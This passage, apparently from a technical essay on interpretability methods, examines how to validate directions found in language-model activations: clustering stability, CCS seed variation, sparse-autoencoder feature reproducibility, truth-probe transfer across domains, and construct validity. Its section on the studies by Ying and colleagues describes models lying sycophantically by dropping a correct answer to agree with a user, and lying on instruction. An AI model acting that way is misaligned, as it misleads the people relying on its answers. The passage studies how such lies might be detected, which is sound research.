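Two clusters can be labeled in only two ways, so if the labels differ on a share q of the texts, the distance is the smaller of q and 1 − q. Taking the smaller value also means that a direction's undetermined sign doesn't matter, because reversing the direction only swaps the two groups. Two unrelated ways of halving 1,000 texts are about 0.49 apart, close to the maximum of 0.5.

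A direction can score any text, so the researcher can compare runs on different samples by scoring one fixed list of texts with the direction from each run. Von Luxburg warns that altering the data too much between runs may destroy the structure the method is meant to find, while altering it very little makes any method look stable.

An average over all texts can hide the loss of a small group. Suppose one run puts 50 of 1,000 texts in a group that somebody names "deceptive", and the next run puts 50 entirely different texts there. The runs still agree on 900 texts, so the distance is only 0.1. *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (Masoero, Thomas et al., 2022) reviews measures for individual clusters. One is the Jaccard index between a cluster and the most similar cluster in the other run. Here that is the other run's large group of 950, which contains all 50 texts. The index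 is 50/950, or about 0.05, which shows that the "deceptive" group has disappeared.

### Why a wrong answer can be stable

Von Luxburg's review centres on a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006 and 2007. It concerns an idealised version of k-means that always finds the best split, the one with the smallest average squared distance from each point to the centre of its cluster. As the samples grow, the instability score falls to zero if the population has a single best split, but stays above zero if several splits tie for best. The theorem holds even when the number of clusters is wrong.

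For example, suppose that the scores form three tight groups of equal size, and a researcher asks for two clusters.

| Positions of the groups | Cost of merging the first two | Cost of merging the last two | Instability in large samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 10 | 1.5 | 8.2 | 0 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.17 |

Two is the wrong number of groups in both rows. In the first, every large sample gives the same wrong answer, because merging the groups at 0 and 3 adds much less error than merging any other pair. In the second, small random differences between samples determine which pair is merged. Two samples give different answers half the time, and those answers differ on the middle third of the points, so the instability is ½ × ⅓ ≈ 0.17.

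The proof follows the same reasoning. In a large sample, the centres that k-means finds are close to the best centres for the whole population. If there is only one best set, the centres from any two large samples are close to it, and so to each other. If there are several, the centres from two samples can be close to different best sets, however large the samples are. Von Luxburg calls the implication "distressing", because ties usually come from symmetry in the data, and natural data are rarely symmetric, so large samples will usually give similar centres.

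Even data without clusters can give stable results. When idealised k-means splits a single bell curve in two, the cut moves slightly from sample to sample, but two runs would disagree on only about 2.4% of texts with 1,000 scores and about 0.24% with 100,000.

Von Luxburg argues that stability is more useful than the theorem suggests, partly because real samples are finite and the disagreement shrinks at different rates for different splits. A cut through a dense region tends to be less stable than a cut through a gap, since more points change sides when it moves. At the same sample size, two well-separated clusters would therefore show less disagreement than the bell curve's 2.4%. Some cuts through dense regions are stable, though she considers these cases artificial.

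Second, real k-means starts from random centres and can get stuck at a local optimum, a split that no small adjustment improves even though a better one exists. She distinguishes jittering, where the boundary shifts a little between samples, from jumping, where runs end at different optima. Runs tend to jump when the researcher asks for too many clusters, because different runs divide different true clusters. With too few, the result may be stable or unstable depending on subtle details of the data. The proofs about jumping cover only the simple case of two well-separated bell curves on a line.

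She thinks completely unstable solutions should clearly be ruled out, but is much less sure that the most stable solution is the best. Similarly, an unstable direction is a poor candidate for a name, but a stable one may come back only because of how the search method works. PCA, for example, will return nearly the same direction from every large sample as long as one direction has more variance than any other, whatever that direction tracks.

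### Comparing two directions

A researcher can compare directions by the labels they give or by the angle between them. The usual measure of angle is the cosine similarity, and researchers take its absolute value when the sign is arbitrary. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a typical (root-mean-square) size of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. Its average absolute value is about 0.0125, by the formula √(2/(πd)) that Jedryszek and Crook (2026) give for d dimensions in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*.

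Comparison with random directions can make a cosine of 0.3 look more impressive than it is, because searches such as PCA and CCS favour directions along which the activations vary a lot. If most of that variation lies in ten dimensions, two random directions within them have an average absolute cosine of about 0.25. A fairer comparison would be with the same search run on data without the relevant structure.

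Two directions with a high cosine can still label texts differently. In the earlier PCA calculation, where Maria's answer was 10% more prominent than the truth, the top component gave the truth direction a weight of 0.66 and Maria's direction a weight of 0.75. Swapping these weights produces a second direction whose cosine with the first is 0.99. On the same activations, the first direction's labels match Maria's answer to every question and the second's match the true answer, so the labels differ on exactly the 100 questions that Maria gets wrong. Conversely, if the activations don't vary along some third direction, adding it to a probe lowers the cosine without changing any labels. Researchers should therefore report both the cosine and the label agreement, and check which texts are labeled differently.

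Two studies show how cosines from resampling can mislead, although both used directions fitted with labels. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the directions were averages of activation differences, meant to change a model's output. For most datasets, a direction from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with a reference direction from 500 pairs. But the 100 pairs came from the same 500, and this overlap alone would produce a cosine of about √(100/500) = 0.45 if the differences were pure noise in many dimensions. If the noise is independent from pair to pair, a cosine of 0.9 with the reference corresponds to only about 0.76 between two separate samples of 100.

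*Molecules Meet Language* (2026) refitted directions for chemical properties on 100 random resamples, and the median cosine with the original direction was close to 1 for nearly all properties. It was also close to 1 for versions of the properties adjusted to reduce the influence of confounds. Stability therefore could not show which directions were free of confounds, and the paper warns against using it for that purpose.

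### CCS runs that differ only in their seed

The CCS loss has several local optima, so the result depends on where the search starts. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" to film reviews, the CCS probes' accuracies at identifying the added word clustered around two values, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. On the topic task, some of the probes for Chinchilla identified the correct answer and others identified the added word. The probes also split when the prompt showed Alice avoiding the answer "company", with almost half matching her answers.

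This is jumping rather than jittering. If a share q of the runs follows one feature, the rest follow another, and the two features give different labels to a share d of the texts, then

instability = 2q(1 − q)d

If the runs split evenly between two unrelated features, d is 0.5 and the instability is 0.25, which is easy to notice. If they split evenly between directions A and B in the running example, d is 0.1 and the instability is only 0.05. Two runs would agree on 95% of the labels on average, even though half of the runs tracked the wrong property. The score is therefore least sensitive to the proxies that best match the truth. Plotting the disagreement for every pair of runs would reveal the split, because half the pairs would agree completely and the other half would disagree on 10% of the texts.

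Keeping only the run with the lowest loss hides how much the results vary between runs, though Mallen and colleagues describe it as the best practice for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues instead reported every run. Keeping one run would be reasonable if a lower loss meant a better truth probe, but a probe that tracks a proxy for truth can have an equally low loss.

On the film reviews, Chinchilla's probes mostly tracked Alice's opinion when the text stated it outright, and they no longer split into two groups. A researcher who checked only stability would have preferred this result to the split, although it was just as wrong about the reviews.

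Schouten and Bloem ran CCS from 30 seeds on each of nine datasets. On comparisons of numbers, every run reached 100% accuracy when they used the activation at the answer. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. On ent_bank, it ranged from 48% to 94% when they used the activation at the full stop. The median there was 93%, so somebody who tried only a few seeds could easily have missed the failures. Similar accuracies don't guarantee similar directions, because two probes that are both right 70% of the time may make different mistakes.

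Their own method calculates its directions exactly instead of searching for them, so the seed has no effect. Its accuracy was about the same as that of CCS where CCS was reliable, and fell between the best and worst CCS runs elsewhere. But on COPA, it always ranks the direction that tracks sentiment first. Such a method always passes the seed test, so only tests that change the data are informative.

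### Features that appear in only one sparse autoencoder

Comparing SAEs is harder because each run returns thousands of features in no particular order. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired features across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. Each feature has one vector that determines when it is active and another that it adds to the rebuilt activation. They counted a feature as shared only if matching with each vector separately gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

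This threshold is far above chance, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.07 with the closest of 131,000 other random directions. Yet two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of them. Two SAEs with 32,000 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%, even though they were trained on the same data in the same order. Across nine runs on that model, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in no other run.

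Many of the unmatched features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something different. A convincing description therefore doesn't show that a feature would reappear after retraining. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

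The agreement depends heavily on how the SAE is designed and trained. It was higher for smaller SAEs, for longer training, and for an older design that penalises activity instead of allowing a fixed number of active features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with only 15 features from five seeds, and on average 93% of them matched. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely measure this consistency, and report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features when the design is well chosen. That average can't be compared with a share of matched features, because it could mean that every feature had a similarity of 0.8, or that three-quarters matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.2.

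The largest of these studies, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature, it calculated the share of other runs that contained a similar feature. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of features in the second group, but that share levelled off at around 8%.

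Removing the stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were also active less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. This suggests that features for rare concepts, which might include deception, are more likely to be unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features in these SAEs were stable, although many still had descriptions that scored well. This is strong evidence that stability is worth checking, because it distinguished the trained model from the untrained one and description scores would not have. The comparison shows that the stable features depend on something the model learned, but not that their names are correct.

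### When the subspace returns but its axes do not

An unstable feature may still reflect something real. Suppose two features of a model lie in a plane. One SAE might describe the plane with axes pointing north and east, and another with axes pointing north-east and south-east. Both find the same plane and can describe every point in it, even though the cosine between any axis of one and any axis of the other is only about 0.71 in absolute value.

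Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could cause instability by building artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds nearly always recovered the 80. A feature learned from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane.

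In GPT-2, the unstable features from one run also occupied much the same subspace as those from another. This subspace was far larger than a plane. Its effective size was about 60% of all the dimensions, compared with 80% for stable features. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length, so knowing that a feature lies in this one does little to narrow down its direction. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

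The evidence may therefore support a claim about a subspace but not about any single feature within it. Suppose several searches return the plane containing A and B, but with different axes each time. A researcher could reasonably say that the plane carries information about both the truth and Maria's answer, but would not be justified in calling one run's first axis "truth", because the next run could return an axis closer to B, or a blend of A and B. Similarly, an inactive "deception" feature would not show that the activations contain no information about deception, since another SAE might divide the same information among different features.

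A small reproducible subspace is still useful. Choosing a direction within a known plane means setting one angle, instead of the thousands of numbers needed in 4,096 dimensions. A few labelled texts could be enough to set that angle, provided that the truth and the proxy differ in some of them.

### Making the results more stable

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights when training SAEs on Pythia-70M. The share of active features found across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, but most features stopped activating. At one setting, 1,699 of the 16,384 remained active, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Much of the rise in the percentage therefore came from having fewer active features. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a more suitable dictionary size, and that training a smaller SAE might work about as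 well.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used those that recurred most often to start a new SAE. After brief training, it rebuilt activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and contained fewer unstable features. The features' stability partly reflects how the researchers chose them, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

Both approaches add a preference for some directions over others. If several directions fit the data equally well, a penalty can make the search return the same one every time, but the choice will reflect the penalty. The search would favour the truth direction over a proxy only if the truth direction had the property the penalty favours, such as smaller weights.

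### Two tools from 2026

Statisticians have recently packaged these checks as software. *ERICA* (Sorooshyari, Rivas and Tibshirani, 2026) repeatedly clusters a random part of the data and assigns the remaining points to the resulting clusters. For each point, it calculates the share of assignments that went to the point's most common cluster. Averaging these shares within each cluster and then across the K clusters gives a score of 1 for complete stability and, in principle, 1/K for none. With few repetitions, 1/K is too low a baseline because random assignments score higher. If each text randomly receives one of two labels ten times, its most common label will account for about 62% of its assignments on average, not 50%. In tests on three breast cancer datasets, some clusters did not replicate.

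*Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)*, by Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026), calculates two scores. For stability, it clusters two overlapping subsamples and compares the labels of the points they share. For generalisability, it trains a classifier to predict the clusters found in one subsample, applies it to the remaining data, and compares its predictions with the clusters found there. Both teams state that stability is necessary but not sufficient. Wycik and colleagues add the second score because simple clusterings can be stable without being informative. However, a proxy present throughout the data would score well on both.

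### Direction B is perfectly stable

In the running example, suppose again that Maria's answer is 10% more prominent than the truth. Each property is always +1 or −1, so its variance barely changes from one sample of questions to another. PCA therefore gives Maria's answer the greater weight every time, and the resulting probe outputs her answer to all 1,000 questions. The instability score is 0, and ERICA's score is 1. CARVE's classifier would also predict the clusters in the remaining data without error, because Maria's answer determines them too.

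If truth were the more prominent property instead, the search would give the true answer every time, and all these scores would be the same. Testing more questions of the same kind would only make the researcher more certain that the search returns the same direction.

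## Whether the direction holds on new data and in new domains

To expose direction B, a researcher needs data that differ from the original 1,000 questions in some relevant way. Researchers normally test a classifier by comparing its answers with the labels on texts they set aside before fitting it. A search without labels has no correct answers to compare with, so researchers have to decide what counts as success.

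Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix, in *Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data*, describe ways to check a clustering on held-out data. The researcher makes every choice, such as the method and the number of clusters, on one part of the data, called the discovery data, and only then turns to the rest, the validation data. In result-based validation, the researcher carries the old result over, for example by assigning each new point to the nearest old cluster centre. In method-based validation, the researcher reruns the whole method on the validation data and compares the new result with the old one.

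Both have counterparts for directions. A researcher can project new activations onto the old direction, or search the new activations for a new direction. Doing both gives two sets of labels for the same texts, which the researcher can compare, as CARVE does for clusters. A 2001 study that Ullmann and colleagues describe did this with clusters of people with spinal pain. The agreement was 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

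Agreement doesn't show what the clusters are, so some researchers also compare them with outside information. In a 2012 breast cancer study, researchers assigned a second group of patients to subtypes found in the first group, and checked that the subtypes had a similar relation to survival in both groups.

Ullmann and colleagues warn that many researchers choose their method using the whole dataset and split it only afterwards, which makes the validation results look too good. Picking the best layer using every labelled question and then reporting accuracy on half of them is the same mistake. Even when researchers split the data first, results are usually slightly worse on the validation data. There is no accepted threshold for success, and Ullmann and colleagues think that whether a validation succeeded has no simple yes or no answer.

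### Prediction strength

Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, turned the comparison of old and new clusters into a single number:

1. Split the data into a training set and a test set.
2. Cluster each set separately into k clusters.
3. Take every pair of test points that share a test cluster, and check whether the training centres would also put them together.
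4. Calculate the share of such pairs in each test cluster, and report the lowest share.

Looking at pairs avoids having to match the clusters of one set to those of the other. Suppose the test texts score 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 11 and 12 on some direction. With k = 2, k-means gives the clusters {0, 1, 2, 5} and {10, 11, 12}. The result then depends on where the training centres lie:

| Training centres | Boundary between them | Pairs kept in {0, 1, 2, 5} | Pairs kept in {10, 11, 12} | Prediction strength |
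|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 11 | 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 8 | 4.5 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 |

In the second row only the text scoring 5 changes sides, but this splits half the pairs in its cluster. If a share q of the points in a large cluster changes sides, about q² + (1 − q)² of its pairs stay together. Tibshirani and Walther recommend the largest k with a prediction strength above 0.8 or 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 allows about 11% of the points in the weakest cluster to change sides.

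Prediction strength worked well in high dimensions, where the gap statistic does poorly. With three clusters in 1,000 dimensions, it found the right number in all 50 simulations, compared with 8 for the gap statistic. It is a much weaker test when the data are scores on a single direction. Tibshirani and Walther proved that dividing round clusters too finely gives a prediction strength of at most about 2/3 in large samples, because the unnecessary cut runs at a different angle each time. Their proof requires at least two dimensions, but scores on a single direction lie on a line, where the angle of the cut can't vary. For 1,000 scores from a single bell curve, the prediction strength would be about 0.9, which meets the usual threshold even though the scores don't form separate clusters.

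Tibshirani and Walther say they would have liked to compare the training clusters with the true groups, but had to use the test clusters instead. This gives a good estimate of how much the result varies between samples, but a poor one of any error that both samples share. For example, if PCA returns B from both halves of the 1,000 questions, the prediction strength is 1.

### How different the new data are

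A random split is the weakest test, since both halves come from the same questions in the same wording. A new topic or a new wording is harder, and a new kind of task, such as going from facts about cities to arithmetic, is usually harder still. For a proxy, though, what matters is whether its relation to the truth has changed. Direction B's accuracy on any set of questions is simply the share that Maria gets right:

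| Test questions | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| Random half of the original set | 100% | 90% |
| New topic that Maria knows equally well | 100% | 90% |
| New topic on which Maria guesses | 100% | 50% |
| New topic on which Maria shares a common misconception | 100% | 20% |

On a random half, B's accuracy would vary by only about 1.3 percentage points between splits. The result in the second row is more worrying because a researcher could reasonably describe it as success on a new topic.

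The last row shows why the researcher should fix which end of the direction means "true" before looking at the new data. Someone who used labels to pick the better-scoring end for each dataset would report 80% for B instead of 20%, and would miss the clearest sign of a proxy.

Rerunning the search can also hide the problem. If Maria's answer is still the more prominent feature in the topic where she guesses, the old and new directions will agree on every text, but both will be right only half the time.

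*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that validating a probe on the original kind of data can leave some ambiguity about what it measures. Resolving that ambiguity requires cases where the concepts it might be measuring give different answers. For a similar reason, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prioritizes performance on new kinds of data over performance on the original kind.

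Success on a split of one dataset may not extend to other sources, but failure on separately collected data is ambiguous. As Ullmann and colleagues point out for clusterings, it could mean that the clusters were never meaningful, or only that the two datasets differ. The dispute over truth directions is largely about how to interpret such failures.

### One truth direction or many

If a language model has a single truth direction, a probe trained in one domain should work in others. *How well do truth probes generalise?* tested this on Llama-2-13b-chat with about 1,500 linear probes, made with eight methods on 18 datasets at ten layers. It compared each probe's accuracy on a dataset with that of the best probe trained directly on that dataset. Of the probes from middle and late layers, 36% reached more than 80% of the best probe's accuracy. The probe that generalised best reached almost 93%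 on average. Methods that used labels appeared to do slightly better than those that didn't.

Recovered accuracy can make a weak probe look better than it is. On a two-choice dataset, guessing recovers 83% of the best probe's accuracy if that probe gets 60%, but only 51% if it gets 99%. A commenter on the post raised a similar worry, and the post's writer replied that the reference accuracies had looked sensible. The datasets clustered by which of the three papers they came from, which suggests that question format affected transfer.

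Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) were much more pessimistic in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B on seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Each model answered the questions, and another language model marked the answers. They then trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether an answer was correct. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge sets but did much worse on most other combinations of training and test sets.

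Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the similarity was above 0.7 for two of the general-knowledge sets. More similar probes tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59. The term "near-orthogonal" overstates how different the other pairs are, since two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.017.

Azizian and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from training a probe on six tasks and testing it on the seventh, which substantially reduced its performance in every case. Replacing the linear probe with a more flexible network did not help. They also tried to limit how often a probe would classify a wrong answer as correct on an unseen task. Their most conservative method classified 9% of wrong answers as correct, but only 24% of right ones. They conclude that language models probably have several irreconcilable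 "geometries of truth".

### Negation, and the choice of layer

Negating a sentence reverses its truth with a small change of wording. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones, and attributed the failure to the probing methods. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the models were the cause. They trained four kinds of supervised probe on statements about six topics, such as cities and inventors, and tested them on negated versions.

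| Model | Topics where the probes transferred to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with or without chat training | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, with or without chat training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

This pattern supports their view that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a very lenient threshold. They also used only one layer per model, and later work found that results depend heavily on the layer.

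In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

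A short calculation explains the reversal. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activation contains

a·t·v + b·t·p·w

where v and w are directions of length one at right angles. The product t·p has a simple meaning here, because it is +1 exactly when the city and the country belong together. For ordinary statements that is the same as being true, so a probe trained on them learns the blend a·v + b·w. Its score is then

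ordinary statement: (a² + b²)·t

negated statement: (a² − b²)·t

If b is larger than a, the probe is right about every ordinary statement and wrong about every negated one. Poulis and colleagues estimated how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7, v explained a share of about 0.10 and w about 0.38. The shares were roughly equal at layer 12, and v dominated in later layers. So in the early layers the probe probably tracked whether the two names belong together, and no random split of the ordinary statements could have revealed this.

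Bao and colleagues took their activations from layers 12 and 13 of the two 8B models, close to where the two directions are evenly matched. Some of the failures they reported might therefore not have occurred in activations from a few layers later.

They had more success with other changes of form. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", on multiple-choice exam questions and on trivia. The probes' results on the exam questions hardly changed even when three of the five worked examples in the prompt were wrong. As a practical test, they sampled answers to trivia questions and kept those that the probe classed as true, which raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. The probe rejected about a fifth of the answers, and by subtraction about 20% of those were correct.

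These trivia results are hard to reconcile with those of Azizian and colleagues, who also tested an 8B Llama 3.1 model on its own answers to trivia questions. One team trained its probes on simple statements and the other on marked answers. The teams also used different layers, with Azizian and colleagues using either the last layer or one three-quarters of the way through the model.

### Harder tasks and different instructions

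Poulis and colleagues also varied how many steps it takes to check a statement. Some statements were about how many cities in a list are in a given country, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations contained information about the longer lists that the first probe missed. Poulis and colleagues think the model handles two cities by checking two facts rather than counting.

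At layer 25, a probe trained on arithmetic statements with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple factual statements, but a probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on statements with three. The number of steps seems to matter more than the subject, although longer statements are also harder in other ways. The low score on three operations may be partly because the model barely represents the answer, since even a probe trained on three-operation statements reached only 0.59 with one set of instructions.

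Poulis and colleagues also found that putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement made the directions for simple facts almost orthogonal to those for the bare statements in many layers. Different wordings of the instruction gave closely aligned directions, so the presence of the question mattered more than its wording. Contrast pairs usually include a question, so a direction found with them may not carry over to ordinary text without one.

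*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes for medical questions failed under negation and on a new collection of texts, but that changing the register, such as from formal to informal language, left the truth direction largely intact.

### Truth when the user expects something else

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile optimistic and pessimistic views on whether such directions hold across domains. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others.

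Ying and colleagues also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. They counted it as a lie when the model abandoned its first answer to agree with the user. For expectation-inverted lying, they prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so they counted the true ones as lies.

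Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both sets, and a probe trained on the expectation-inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. But a single probe trained on all the data together did well on every set. Ying and colleagues conclude that some directions work in all domains and some in only one, with others in between.

The labels in the expectation-inverted set treat true statements as lies, so a direction that tracked literal truth perfectly would score close to 0 there. A truth direction is therefore not faulty if it fails on this set, although a score of 0.55 suggests that the prompt disturbed whatever the probe was tracking. "Truth" is the wrong name for the jointly trained direction, because to do well everywhere it has to rank true statements higher in ordinary prompts and lower when the user expects lies. "Honesty, given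 what the user expects" would be a better name.

The sycophancy result is more troubling, because someone might want a truth direction precisely to detect when a model is telling people what they want to hear. Chat training seems to make the probes worse at this. In the 70B model, probes trained on the other kinds of truth, except ethics, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying before chat training and 0.62 after.

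Ying and colleagues could predict almost perfectly which probes would transfer (R² = 0.98), using a version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary:

similarity = (w₁ᵀΣw₂)/√(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Ordinary cosine similarity gave only 0.56. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. Since the probe trained on those texts classifies nearly all of them correctly, another probe whose scores correlate with its scores must do well too. The result therefore doesn't explain why some directions transfer and others don't.

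### What a failed transfer leaves open

Ying and colleagues argue that a failed transfer may mean only that the search missed a common direction. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations in one domain are t·v + 3t·u, where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and u and v are orthogonal unit vectors. The direction v tracks truth in every domain, while u tracks something that happens to match truth in this one. A probe trained here learns v + 3u. In a second domain the activations are t·v + 3s·u, where s is +1 or −1 at random. The probe's score is now t + 9s, which always has the sign of s, so the probe is right half the time, even though v alone would be right every time in both domains.

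Training on both domains would favour v, but joint training can also succeed when no common direction exists, so the success of the jointly trained probe doesn't show that there is one. If truth appears as t·v₁ in one domain and as t·v₂ in another, where v₁ and v₂ are unit vectors at right angles, then v₁ + v₂ gives the score t in both. Azizian and colleagues found that one probe trained on all seven tasks did almost as well as seven separate probes, and about as well as a probe made by adding the seven together. They took this as evidence that the directions were separate. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be blends of this kind.

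Leaving a domain out of the joint training is a better test, because there is no reason to expect a sum of separate directions to work in a domain that contributed nothing to it. Azizian and colleagues ran tests with six training tasks, and their results count against a common direction. But Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which training on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly to other tasks. Six tasks may be too few to cancel out the other features that happen to match the truth in each task.

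### What a successful transfer leaves open

A researcher would learn no more about B from ten new topics on which Maria is right 90% of the time than from one such topic. Transfer rules out only proxies whose relation to the truth changes between the domains. For instance, passing the negation test is good evidence that a probe isn't just detecting whether two names belong together.

The tests in these four studies cannot rule out some proxies for truth. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture an overlap between objective truth and what people widely believe. The true statements in their training set are mostly well known, such as which country a city is in. Truth and common belief still match almost as closely when the test moves from cities to inventors, or from statements to trivia questions. The surprising transfer from arithmetic to cities has a similar weakness,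 since in both cases the true ending may just be the one the model predicted.

### Where the dispute stands

Part of the disagreement comes from studying different targets. Poulis and colleagues distinguish the truth of a statement the model reads from the correctness of an answer it writes, and a model could represent these differently.

| Study | What the probe had to predict | Largest model | Transferred well | Transferred badly |
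|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | Whether the model's own answer is correct | 8B | Among general-knowledge questions | To biology and mathematics |
| Bao and colleagues | Whether a statement or answer is true | 70B | To questions, "and" and "or" | To negation in the weakest models |
| Poulis and colleagues | Whether a statement is true | 9B | To negation in middle layers | To longer counts and sums |
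| Ying and colleagues | Whether a statement is true, or honest | 70B | Among five kinds of truth | To both kinds of lying |

The evidence for a shared direction is fairly strong for simple statements, at least in the middle layers of the more capable models. But no direction in these studies has worked across all tasks, layers and instructions without training on them. It is unclear whether stronger models would be more consistent. Bao and colleagues' trend suggests they would, but the largest model in any of the four studies has 70 billion parameters, and chat training made the sycophancy result worse.

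All four studies trained their probes with labels, so they avoided the added risk that a search without labels can find a more prominent feature instead of truth. If a direction found on short factual statements still separates true from false when the statements are negated, a researcher has some reason to use it on other short factual statements, but much less reason to trust it in a long conversation with a user who wants a particular answer.

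## Whether the score follows the concept when a rival is pulled apart from it

New data can reveal that a score tracks a proxy instead of the target concept only if the relation between the two happens to change. A researcher who suspects a particular proxy can change that relation deliberately, by collecting texts in which the proxy and the concept disagree or by editing texts so that only the proxy changes. Psychologists developed the reasoning behind such tests in the 1950s, when they too were naming scores after properties they could not observe directly.

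### Construct validity

Psychologists can check a test that only has to predict exam marks against the marks, but they have no such criterion for a test of anxiety, because sweating, self-description and a psychiatrist's opinion are all imperfect signs of it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses how to defend the claim that a score measures a property like anxiety, which the paper calls a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that the evidence supports this claim.

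In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a test's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. Someone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other explanations, such as academic aspiration. If the test measures aspiration, the correlation should change when the threat is to the students' money instead of their marks. They then imagine that the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of the students' tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The negligible correlations make it fairly safe to reject the academic aspiration explanation. Even then, they conclude, researchers can adopt an interpretation but never prove it correct.

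They also require researchers to define the construct. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. "Truth" is just as ambiguous when some researchers mean the facts and others mean what the model believes.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

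Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same concept. Discriminant evidence is that a score does not agree too closely with measures of other concepts. Collecting both requires at least two concepts and two methods, because every score reflects the method as well as the concept. The table gives some correlations from their invented example, for concepts X and Y.

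| | X, method 1 | Y, method 1 | X, method 2 | Y, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, method 1 | 0.89 | | | |
| Y, method 1 | 0.51 | 0.89 | | |
| X, method 2 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.93 | |
| Y, method 2 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

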